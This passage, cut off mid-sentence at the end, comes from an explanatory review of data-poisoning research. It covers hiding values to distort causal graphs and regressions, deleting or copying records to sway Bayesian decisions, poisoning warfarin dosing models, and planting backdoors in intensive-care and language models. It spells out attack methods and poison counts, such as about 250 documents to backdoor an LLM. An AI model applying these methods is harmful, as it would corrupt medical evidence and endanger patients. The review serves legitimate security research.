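The adversary hides a larger share of the records in categories that are too common for the target, until the visible proportions match the target's. The visible records then look like a random sample from a population in which smoking is harmless. A modeller who assumes that the hidden values resemble the visible ones will learn the wrong graph. *Deception by Omission* proves that, with unlimited data, the target is a best possible fit for this modeller.

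Rejection sampling hides half of the patients, whereas withholding 22 ill smokers hides only 11%. But withholding the ill smokers also halves the clinic's overall illness rate, from 20% to 10%, which an auditor with independent figures might well notice. The resulting data also diverge more from the truth, by 0.082 compared with 0.032 for rejection sampling. Hiding a strong link by rejection sampling requires withholding a lot of data, because the largest ratio determines how much the adversary must withhold. In a graph with many variables, the adversary can withhold less by hiding only the values of the two variables the arrow connects, along with any other direct causes of the variable it points to, and leaving the rest of each record intact.

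The group's second method gives the adversary more control over the amount hidden. It trains a small neural network that takes a record and outputs the probability of hiding each value. During training, the method repeatedly simulates the modeller's analysis and adjusts the network to move the result towards the target. It can also penalise the network for hiding too much.

### How well the attack on graphs worked

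The group tried to remove one arrow from each of three graphs. The first was a simulated graph of three variables with 1,000 records, in which one variable influences the other two. The neural network hid 27% of all values, or 40% of those in the two columns where it could hide values. The second was a simulated graph of six variables with 50,000 records, which the group attacked by rejection sampling. The third used real measurements of 11 variables in a protein-signalling network, with 853 samples. The neural network hid 13.9% of all values, or 51% of those in three columns.

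The modeller used four approaches. MissDAG fits a graph directly to incomplete data, assuming values are missing at random. The group ran it from five starting points. MissPC is a version of the PC algorithm for incomplete data. In the other two approaches, the modeller filled each gap with the column's average and then ran NOTEARS or PC. The table gives the share of trials in which the learned graph lacked the target arrow, first for the attack and then for random omission of the same amount of data.

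| Modeller's method | Three variables | Six variables | Protein data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MissDAG | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0–100% | 70–95% / 15–50% |
| MissPC | 100% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Averages, then NOTEARS | 100% / 0% | 60% / 0% | 100% / 45% |
| Averages, then PC | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 65% |

In the three-variable test, the attack removed the arrow every time and changed no others, even though the group had designed it against methods like MissDAG, not PC. Random omission never removed the arrow, so the choice of which values to omit mattered.

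The six-variable test was much less successful. To keep the amount of hidden data reasonable, the group chose a weak arrow, with a strength of 0.4, and tried only to reduce its apparent strength to 0.25. NOTEARS drops arrows weaker than 0.3, so this removed the arrow from its output in some trials. PC has no such cutoff, and an independence test can easily detect a link of 0.25 in the roughly 15,000 records that remained complete. Even this attack hid 70% of the values in the two target columns. When MissDAG ran from one of its starting points, hiding that much data at random also removed the arrow in every trial.

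On the protein data, the attack's perfect score under MissPC means little, because random omission also removed the arrow in every trial. The target was an arrow that NOTEARS found in the complete data, and PC may never have found it. The NOTEARS results are better evidence, since the attack removed the arrow in 100% of trials and random omission in 45%. Under MissDAG and NOTEARS, the attack also caused fewer unintended changes to the graph than random omission did, so a modeller worried about missing data in general could find the poisoned result more stable. But a modeller who counted the missing values in each column would see that half the values were missing for three of the variables.

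### Hiding a predictor in a regression

Many risk scores are regression models, which estimate how much each predictor contributes to an outcome. In the 2024 paper, Koyuncu and colleagues adapted the attack to three common ways of handling missing values before fitting such a model.

The simplest way to handle missing values is to delete every incomplete row, but this lets the adversary remove a patient from the analysis by hiding one value. Another way is mean imputation, which replaces a missing value with the column's average. If the adversary hides the very high blood pressure of a patient who later had a stroke, the data will show a stroke at average blood pressure. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other values. It is harder to exploit, but the analyst has to learn the prediction rule from the rows in which the value is visible, and the adversary has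 chosen which rows those are.

In one illustration, each point belongs to one of two classes and has two predictors, $x$ and $y$. Hiding $x$ for 8.4% of the points makes the fitted boundary between the classes horizontal, so the model's predictions do not depend on $x$. Its accuracy falls only from 83.6% to 83.1%. The p-value for $x$ is 0.688, so an analyst would normally report that $x$ has no significant effect. A high p-value means only that the test did not find an effect, but readers often take it as evidence that there is none.

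The group then tested four public data sets, on house prices, wine quality, credit risk and the progression of diabetes. In each, it chose one highly significant predictor and hid values only in that column. The predictor always became insignificant when the attack matched the analyst's method of handling missing values, but never when the same number of values was hidden at random. In the wine data, the p-value for alcohol content was about $4 \times 10^{-43}$ with complete data. After the adversary hid 5.5% of the alcohol values and the analyst replaced them with the average, the p-value rose to 0.81, while accuracy on untouched data fell only from 72.4% to 72.1%.

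The loss of accuracy was larger in the housing data, where the attacks targeted districts' median income, a strong predictor of house prices. The mean-imputation attack hid 18% of the incomes and raised the model's prediction error by about 40%. The row-deletion attack had to hide 40% of the incomes. An adversary can remove a predictor from a model without a noticeable loss of accuracy only if the other predictors can largely replace it. This is common in medicine, where many measurements rise and fall together, but it is not always the case.

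The adversary also has to anticipate the analyst's method for handling missing data. Attacks designed for mean imputation often failed against other methods, but attacks designed for row deletion transferred fairly well. The most robust method was MICE, which fills gaps by predicting each incomplete column from the others in turn. With MICE, the predictor stayed significant in the housing and wine data but not in the credit and diabetes data. The tests used a single set of filled-in values from MICE. Analysts often pool several sets, which the group notes might weaken the attack.

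### Discarding the least useful records

No defence existed for this kind of attack, so the group tried data valuation, which was designed to defend against inserted records. It scores each training record by how much it helps predict a separate set of clean data, and the analyst discards the lowest-scoring records before training. The available methods cannot score incomplete records, so in these tests the analyst first filled in missing values with averages.

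A method called KNN Shapley made income significant again in the housing data, but only after the analyst had discarded 30% of the records. In the wine data, a method called LAVA failed to make alcohol significant even when the analyst discarded half the records. The p-value fell to about 0.1, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. A coefficient can also be significant and still be far from its true value. Despite the defence, the fitted coefficients remained six to seven times closer to the adversary's target than to their true values. Discarding records can remove some of the misleading averages, but it can't restore the values that the adversary hid.

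### Reversing the sign of a treatment effect

*Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the regression paper, describes an attack on an estimate of an average treatment effect. The data cover 11,400 pairs of twins who each weighed less than two kilograms at birth. The treatment is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death in infancy. Mortality was 16.08% among the heavier twins and 17.69% among the lighter, so the true effect is −1.61 percentage points. To imitate an ordinary observational study, the researchers kept one randomly chosen twin from each pair.

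The adversary wanted the estimate to be +10 points, which would mean that heavier babies were far more likely to die. It could not alter or hide birth weight or mortality, and hid values only for the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain. Hiding these values can shift the estimate because the analysis adjusts for both variables. Suppose the adversary hides the length of pregnancy for heavier twins who were born very prematurely and died. Mean imputation replaces the hidden values with the average length, so the model attributes these deaths to the twins being heavier instead of to prematurity.

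Koyuncu and colleagues also varied the share of records under the adversary's control. These are the average estimates, in percentage points, for four estimators after mean imputation:

| Records under adversary's control | Linear model | Causal forest | TARNet | T-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.9 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 75% | 10.1 | 3.3 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

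The adversary planned its omissions using only a simple logistic regression, but they misled all four estimators: a linear model, a causal forest (which combines many decision trees), and two neural networks, TARNet and T-Net. With full control of the data, it needed to hide only 7.2% of the values in the two columns. When it supplied half the records, it could still reverse the estimate's sign under every estimator. When it supplied a quarter, the linear model and the causal forest still gave the wrong sign, but T-Net did not, and TARNet's estimates varied so much between runs that their average is weak evidence. The attack also inflated the estimate when the analyst used MICE to fill in the missing values.

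### Deleting and copying whole records

Adversarial missingness usually leaves visible gaps. An adversary who deletes whole records leaves none, and one who can also duplicate records has a further way to change the balance of the evidence without inventing anything. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study both against Bayesian analysis. A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution expressing what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with each record to obtain a posterior. If the adversary includes record $X_i$ a total of $w_i$ times, the posterior for an unknown quantity $\theta$ becomes

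$$\pi_w(\theta \mid X) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_i p(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}$$

A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 duplicates it. The adversary chooses a desired posterior and a limit on the total number of deletions and copies. Records that fit the desired posterior better than the posterior from the unaltered data are candidates for copying, and those that fit it worse are candidates for deletion.

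Their most striking result comes from a randomised trial in Mexico, which tested whether offering small loans raised the profits of 16,560 businesses. The average estimated effect was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% posterior probability of containing the effect, just included zero. After the adversary made 20 deletions and copies, equivalent to 0.12% of the data, the average was 6.28 and the interval excluded zero, running from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker would conclude that the loans work. Randomisation did not prevent this because the adversary changed the data afterwards. The attack also substantially changed the estimated spread of profits, which suggests that it relied on a few businesses with extreme results. Hospital costs and lengths of stay have similarly extreme values, so changing a few records may also distort their averages.

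Other conclusions were harder to change. In a set of 404 records of house prices, altering about 7% of the data reduced the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8. The estimated effect of a house's age hardly changed, so an analyst who checked the other coefficients would have noticed little wrong. Carreau and colleagues found that the attack picked similar records under two different priors, so an adversary may not need to know the analyst's prior. Removing duplicates is an incomplete defence because, as they point out, real data contain genuine duplicates and an adversary can carry out the attack using only deletions.

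*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes an attack on the decision itself. This is easier in one respect, because the adversary only has to push the expected benefit of one option below that of another, rather than specify a whole posterior. The paper's example uses measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from 919 homes in Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether to require work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the regulator should require it. Deleting seven homes from the data lowers the expected health cost to 1,976 and reverses the decision.

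All seven homes were in other counties. The model estimates each county's radon level partly from homes in that county and partly from the pattern across the state, so changes elsewhere affect the estimate for Lake County. Analysts use the same kind of model to compare hospitals, because it steadies the estimates for hospitals with few patients. Withholding records at one hospital could therefore change a conclusion about patients at another, where a local audit would find nothing missing.

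Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was already close, and they assume an adversary who knows the data, the model and the regulator's costs. In a second example, the evidence was stronger, so the attack was larger. Deleting 20 of 152 soil samples (13%) made a clear association between flooding and zinc pollution nearly vanish. The deleted sites were not simply the most extreme ones, and the simpler approach of deleting the 20 samples that most supported the association had much less effect.

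## How far can poisoned records move a dose, a risk score or a diagnosis?

How far one false record moves a predicted dose depends on which patient it describes, as well as on how wrong its dose is. Suppose a clinic predicts the weekly dose of a blood thinner from body weight by fitting a straight line. It has 20 patients, four each at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 kg, and their doses in milligrams lie exactly on the line

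$$\text{dose} = 14 + 0.3 \times \text{weight}$$

An adversary then adds one invented patient whose recorded dose is 30 mg below this line. The clinic refits the line, which now predicts these doses:

| Training records | 50 kg | 70 kg | 90 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true patients | 29.0 mg | 35.0 mg | 41.0 mg |
| Plus an invented 70 kg patient on 5 mg | 27.6 mg | 33.6 mg | 39.6 mg |
| Plus an invented 130 kg patient on 23 mg | 32.8 mg | 34.2 mg | 35.6 mg |

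Adding the invented 70 kg patient lowers every dose by 1.4 mg. Adding the invented 130 kg patient cuts the line's slope from 0.30 to 0.07, so light patients get too much and heavy patients too little, while the dose for a patient of average weight hardly changes.

The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps between recorded and predicted doses. To get closer to a false record in the middle of the data, the line has to move away from everyone else. To get closer to one at the far end, it can pivot, which barely affects its fit to patients near the middle. Statisticians call a record's ability to pull the line towards itself its leverage:

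$$h_i = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the patient's weight, $\bar{x}$ is the average weight and $N$ is the number of records, with the new record included in both the average and the count. An added record's leverage is the fraction of the original gap between its dose and the line that closes when the line is refitted. Leverage is 0.05 for the 70 kg patient and 0.49 for the 130 kg patient, so the line moves almost halfway to the 130 kg patient's false dose. That dose also looks less wrong, because it is only 15.4 mg from the new line, compared with 28.6 mg for the 70 kg patient.

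Real dosing models use many predictors, and a patient can have high leverage because of an unusual combination of values even if each value is ordinary by itself.

### Warfarin doses

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression. One of its data sets covered 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow range of safe doses. The group used 1,400 of the records and trained a model on a third of those to predict each patient's dose from demographic details, two genes and other medicines.

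The attack copies randomly chosen patients and replaces their doses with extreme ones. It then refits the model repeatedly, each time moving the false records in the direction that most increases the model's error. Every value has to stay within the range of the real data, so a simple range check would not catch the false records. Each move takes a false record away from the fitted line and further along the direction in which the line is already tilting. The most effective records therefore end up near the corners of the permitted range, as the leverage formula would suggest.

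Jagielski and colleagues tested several versions of linear regression, including LASSO and ridge, which both penalise large coefficients. With false records making up 20% of the training data, predicted doses changed by at least the following amounts:

| Share of patients | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

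The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and an increase of 139% would raise that to 72 mg. When about 40 training records (8%) were false, the dose still changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

These figures show how much damage is possible, but not that an adversary could do it unnoticed. The attack did not target particular patients and made the model's overall error as large as it could. A clinic that compared the new doses with its past prescriptions would see the problem at once. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the same method could target chosen patients, but they did not test this.

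Keeping the training data secret would have helped little. An attack the group designed using a separate sample of warfarin patients increased the model's error slightly more than one designed using the actual training data. The group also tried a much cruder attack, which needs only the variables' averages, how the variables vary together, and the ability to query the model. It did about as much damage to ridge regression on the warfarin data.

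A smaller attack may be more dangerous because its effects are easier to mistake for ordinary error. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) also studied warfarin dosing, using models about as accurate as the best available. Poisoning 2% of the data reduced the number of patients who would receive an acceptable dose by up to 22%. Both papers also propose defences. The earlier paper's defence, TRIM, repeatedly refits the model without the records that fit worst.

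### Changing a diagnosis

An adversary has less control over the output of a model that chooses a class, such as "ill" or "healthy", because poisoning can only switch the output from one class to another. Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, designed an attack that works on such models whatever algorithm trained them, and tested it with six algorithms on five healthcare data sets. The added records could make one chosen diagnosis more likely or cause errors in general. The attack worked when the adversary had only summary statistics of the training data and sometimes without any access to the data, though less well. To detect poisoning, the group proposed watching several measures of accuracy for unexpected changes, which helps only if the poisoning changes them.

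How much accuracy a poisoned model loses depends partly on its algorithm. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020) altered 30% of the training data for a patient-monitoring system. Accuracy fell by 28% with logistic regression but only 2% with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found the same pattern with images of handwritten digits. With 20% of the data poisoned by wrong labels, logistic regression lost 7 percentage points of accuracy, while the random forest never lost more than 0.75 points.

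A likely reason is that every record in a logistic regression affects the same few coefficients, whereas a decision tree bases each prediction on patients with similar values. If the false labels are scattered, correct labels outnumber them in most groups of similar patients. An attacker with a specific target can instead concentrate the false labels in one group.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested data poisoning on a model that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data, made the model misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck could lower accuracy by at most about 3 points, which the paper considers less than the normal variation between training runs. Similarly, if a disease affects 3% of a clinic's patients, a diagnostic model that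 starts missing every case would lose at most 3 points of overall accuracy.

The adversary relabelled only 0.5% of the training data, but that was about one in six of the trucks, since the paper's percentages imply there were fewer than 300. In a clinic with 10,000 records and 300 cases of a disease, a comparable attack would change about 50 diagnoses. An audit of a random sample of the records would probably find few or none of these, though a review of every patient with symptoms of the disease might find many.

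### Missing values as a trigger

Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor triggered by a particular pattern of blank fields (*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*). They trained models on a public database of intensive-care records from one American hospital to predict whether a patient will die there.

The models receive 17 measurements for each of a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, which makes a table of 816 cells. On average, 57% of the cells are empty. Software fills each empty cell with the patient's previous value or, if there is none, a default. It also gives the model a second table, the mask, which shows which values staff measured. Developers include the mask because it improves predictions.

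To plant the backdoor, the adversary chooses one pattern of measured and missing cells and imposes it on some of the training patients' records by deleting some readings and filling some blanks with the values the software would have supplied anyway. The adversary also reverses these patients' recorded outcomes, so the model learns to associate the pattern with the false outcome. Imposing the same pattern on a new patient's record then produces the prediction the adversary wants. A random pattern would look strange to anyone familiar with intensive-care records, so the group trained a neural network on patterns from real records to generate more natural ones.

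The group attacked four kinds of model in both directions, making survivors look likely to die and dying patients look likely to survive. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model picks out the patients who die. Random guessing would score 0.115 on these data. Poisoning 2% of the training data lowered the score by as much as 0.45 on patients with the trigger, to below random guessing, but by only 0.01 on average on patients without it.

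In the simplest model, a linear one, poisoning 0.4% of the data produced the chosen prediction for 98% of patients with the trigger. An attack that members of the group published in 2021 needed 3% to do the same. That attack's trigger was a set of small errors added to the measurements themselves. Joe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new trigger being identical in every record, which makes it easier for a model to learn.

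The attack on dying patients became easier to notice when the group poisoned 5% of the data, because the models became worse at recognising other deaths. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so the adversary was relabelling more than a third of the deaths.

Aiming the backdoor at one group of patients also took extra work. When the adversary reversed the outcomes only of patients weighing over 80 kg, the models responded to the trigger in lighter patients too. To prevent this, the adversary had to add the trigger to some lighter patients' records while leaving their outcomes correct. Most of the models then responded mainly when the patient was heavy.

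The attack depends on the mask, so it would probably do little against a model without one. The adversary must also be able to edit a patient's record just before the model reads it. Someone with that access could enter false readings without poisoning the model, but a doctor might question an impossible blood pressure more readily than a missing reading, which is routine.

### Newer models, images and shared training

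Later work has planted backdoors in more kinds of clinical model. *BadCLM* (2024) planted one in language models that read clinical notes. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average and worked about equally well in both directions, which agrees with the intensive-care results. It appears to describe the same experiments as *BadCLM*, so it is probably not an independent confirmation.

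In medical imaging, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes backdoors as an established area of research. One earlier attack that the paper discusses uses no visible patch as a trigger and instead hides the trigger in the image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns of variation that make up a picture. According to the paper, hospital security teams lack detection software that they can install and use.

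*BAPLe++* (2026) considers hospitals that adapt a large pretrained medical model to a task by training only a small add-on, called a prompt. A dishonest contractor given correctly labelled data by the hospital could return a prompt with a backdoor in it. An adversary could also publish such a prompt in a public repository, and may not need any access to the hospital's data to do so. In both cases, the hospital's records and the main model's weights would be unchanged, and tests on clean images would not reveal the backdoor.

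In federated learning, where several sites train one model without pooling their data, the number of dishonest sites can be a poor guide to the danger. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested this on an image classifier, not a medical model, by relabelling one class of pictures, circles, and found that the effect depended on the share of all circles that the adversary relabelled. One dishonest participant in ten had no effect, because it held only 31 circles. Three dishonest participants who held 64% of the circles made the model give the adversary's chosen answer 12.6% of the time. A different set, made up of half the participants, had no effect. If the same is true in hospitals, one dishonest specialist centre that treats most patients with a rare cancer could do more harm than several dishonest general hospitals. The paper found that backdoors behave differently from relabelling.

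The early findings have mostly held up in these later experiments. Small shares of poisoned data can still plant a backdoor, and scattered false labels still harm linear models more than random forests. But several of the most detailed recent results come from digits, vehicle sounds and drawings, so the exact percentages may not apply to patients.

### Are a few hundred records always enough?

Abtahi makes a much stronger claim, that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model however large its training set is, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. If this were true in general, collecting more data would not protect a model from poisoning.

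The claim comes from a review of 41 published studies. A table in the paper lists ranges for six kinds of model and gives each a medical use, such as "clinical documentation and diagnosis". Most of the underlying experiments used standard collections of text or everyday images, simulated environments or artificial feedback. The table mentions "some" medical images in its entry for convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, and none in the other five entries.

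The evidence that the size of the training set does not matter comes mainly from a 2025 preprint by Souly, Rando and colleagues on large language models. For image models, Abtahi states that an attack takes about 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether the network was trained on 10,000 or 1 million images, citing a 2019 paper on backdoors by Gu and colleagues. Other entries have weaker support. The entry for vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020, cites a 2018 paper, and the entry for federated learning cites a paper about fine-tuning language models to follow instructions.

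Abtahi's explanation is that training usually passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give a model 750 to 1,250 exposures to poisoned data, regardless of how much clean data there is. This explanation is plausible for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because no clean record contains the trigger, so none teaches the model the correct response to it.

The explanation does not apply when clean records conflict with the poisoned ones. If the clinic in the dosing example had 2,000 real patients instead of 20, the invented 130 kg patient would reduce the slope only from 0.300 to 0.296. In the Chest Clinic network, removing the arrow from travel to tuberculosis took about ten times as many altered records when the data set was ten times as large.

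This matters for Abtahi's main imaging scenario, in which 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million make a model miss pneumonia in patients from certain demographic groups. If group membership is the trigger, the training data would normally also include thousands of correctly labelled images from that group, which would counteract the poisoned ones. A rare mark on the image would work better as a trigger, but then the model would miss pneumonia only in images with that mark.

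Abtahi gives five of the paper's eight hypothetical scenarios a medium confidence rating and the other three a low one: the fake patients, the organ-allocation attack and the manipulation of intensive-care triage during a crisis. None receives a high rating, which would require direct support from experiments relevant to healthcare.

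## Can medical language models and knowledge graphs be poisoned?

Researchers have poisoned both medical language models and knowledge graphs in experiments, using the kinds of text people post online. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. A medical knowledge graph is a network of drugs, genes and diseases, and software builds its links from claims in published papers.

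### From web pages and journals to training data

Developers use crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, to collect most of their training text. They extract the plain text, filter out pages that look repetitive or badly written, and add curated collections such as journal articles. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the parts of The Pile, a public training set of this kind, by how easily an outsider could add misinformation. They classed Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, as vulnerable, and the two collections of biomedical papers from PubMed as stable, because people vet what goes into them. PubMed supplies most of The Pile's mentions of medical concepts, but a significant number come from Common Crawl.

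Much of what people post never reaches a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page would get through, using a simulation that posted nothing on real sites. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed all the filters. Multiplying these figures gives 0.13%, the share of crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only about half that share of the documents in the training set they studied.

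The estimate is rough because it relies on one developer's filters, and some sites may block automated comments in ways the simulation could not detect. Unlike comments, text in automatically placed advertisements had almost no chance of getting through, because the text that crawlers save does not include the advertisement's content.

### Two thousand articles about vaccines

Alber's group replaced part of The Pile with false medical articles written by a language model, then trained new models on the altered dataset. The models were small by current standards, with 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Reviewers who did not know which model had written a passage judged whether it could harm a patient.

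The group began by replacing 0.5% or 1% of the training text, then tried replacing much smaller amounts with vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles increased harmful content by 4.8%. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, more than 7% of answers were harmful at 0.001% poisoning and more than 10% at 0.01%. The group did not find an amount too small to have an effect.

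The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, which contain few questions on any one topic. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) later found a similar result in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, where they taught a 9-billion-parameter model false capital cities. On a broad exam of about 14,000 questions, the model scored 0.31 percentage points below a copy trained on matching true statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

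Unlike chatbots, the models in the vaccine experiment had learned only to continue text, and the researchers prompted them with fragments such as a vaccine's name followed by "risks". The experiment is good evidence that a little misinformation can change what a model writes about a topic. It is weaker evidence about what a finished medical assistant would tell a doctor, because developers train assistants further before releasing them.

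### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

Alber and colleagues assumed that an adversary has to replace a fixed share of the training text, so they calculated that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles instead of 2,000. If that assumption is right, larger models are harder to poison simply because they train on more text.

An attacker does not appear to need more poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a larger model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even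 though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The trigger produced gibberish rather than false medical advice, and a doctor would notice gibberish at once. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with triggers that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests, but they did not test false medical claims. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoor meant to make a model misuse software tools never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the training set.

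Unlike a rare trigger, a false claim about vaccines competes with a great deal of accurate text. Graf's results suggest that this text can dilute the claim less than extra patients diluted the invented record in the dosing example. Her group trained models on short passages that favoured one product over a rival, such as Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's, and measured how often each model then preferred the favoured product. Two of the models were each trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. The one with 65 million parameters shifted by 9.5 percentage points and the one with 709 million by 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on about eleven times as much clean text.

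This comparison involves two models and three pairs of brands, and the web may contain little text that compares those brands. On a subject like vaccine safety, where accurate text is plentiful, the share of false text could matter much more. Nobody has tested this by adding accurate text on a medical topic while keeping the number of false articles constant.

### Does later training remove the poison?

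After a model has learned from its large text collection, developers usually train it on examples of requests and good responses. This step, called instruction tuning, removed most of the product preferences. In the largest model Graf and colleagues tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, it cut a shift of 11.2 points to 2.3. Smaller models kept more of the shift.

Backdoors can be more persistent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), they survived several stages of clean training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, probably because no clean example contains the trigger.

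It is less clear whether false medical claims survive later attempts to correct them. Alber and colleagues tried fine-tuning a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers, telling a model to follow the best medical evidence, and giving it relevant abstracts from PubMed. None of these significantly reduced harmful output. But the tests were limited, because the PubMed test used only nine different abstracts, and the researchers note that models trained to follow instructions might respond better.

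Correcting a model's false answers may also leave other damage in place. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only a language model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. They trained a model on false capitals and then on the true ones. When asked directly, the corrected model preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time. In the game, the program picked the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The program succeeded 88.4% of the time with a model that had received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals.

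This happened when the false statements replaced the true ones in the training data. When the training data contained both, accuracy in the game after correction was 82.7%. An adversary who posts on the web can usually add text but not remove other people's, so the milder result is probably closer to what such an adversary could achieve.

Their other experiment used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police arrested more than 180 people for arson, whereas police had charged 24 people over fires they were suspected of lighting deliberately. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those answers gave the figure 183. In another test, models trained on passages with the correct figure of 24 still learned to report arrests if the passages used the word "arrests". Similarly, a model might not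 repeat an invented statistic about a drug's side effects but still describe the drug as unusually safe, and a check that searched only for the statistic would miss this.

Fine-tuning can also introduce poison. Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned BioGPT, a biomedical language model based on the older GPT-2, in this way. They trained one version on 65,000 breast-cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic and then added poisoned examples that named the wrong treatment. When asked what to prescribe for diarrhoea caused by cancer treatment, the poisoned model recommended mesna instead of loperamide. It correctly explained that mesna protects the lining of the bladder, which made the answer sound informed although it did not address the question.

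The poisoned model scored better than the clean one on a standard measure of fluency. Its answers overlapped less with the correct answers than the clean model's did (0.73 compared with 1.00), so measuring overlap could have revealed the poisoning. The experiment did not vary the number of poisoned examples, so it shows that the attack can work but not how few poisoned examples it needs. The study also describes an attack that edits the model's parameters directly, which is not data poisoning.

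### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues built a screen that checks each answer before anyone reads it, instead of trying to remove the poison from the model. A second language model, GPT-4, breaks the answer into claims with three parts, such as "aspirin", "may treat" and "headache". The screen searches for the closest matching concepts and relationship in a knowledge graph of 416,302 medical claims. If the graph does not contain the claim, the screen flags the answer as potentially harmful. For a negative statement, such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the result.

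The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Overall, it classified 78.1% correctly. These three figures fit together only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful and the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In practice, far fewer answers would be harmful. This is what the same rates would mean for 1,000 answers if 7% were harmful:

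| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 70 harmful answers | 64 | 6 |
| 930 harmless answers | 525 | 405 |

Only about one warning in nine would be correct, and a clinic would have to review more than half of all answers.

Many false alarms probably occur because the screen treats any claim missing from the graph as false. When the group replaced the graph with a large medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, the screen recognised only about 11% of true relationships. The vocabulary had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The screen would also flag a newly discovered treatment that its reference did not yet include.

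The screen also relies on its graph being correct. Software built the graph from PubMed papers, so a false paper could add a false claim to it.

### One abstract among 3.8 million

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much damage one false paper could do to such a graph. They first built a graph from the abstracts of 3,818,528 papers. Software found the names of drugs, genes and diseases in each sentence and used the words connecting two names to determine how they were related. A sentence reporting that a drug relieved a disease, for example, became a "treats" link between them. If different papers implied different relationships for the same pair, the graph used the most common one. The finished graph linked 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

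Researchers use such graphs to find new uses for drugs. A ranking program gives every drug, gene and disease a list of numbers, and gives each type of relationship a list too. In DistMult, one of the three programs the group tested, the score for a link is

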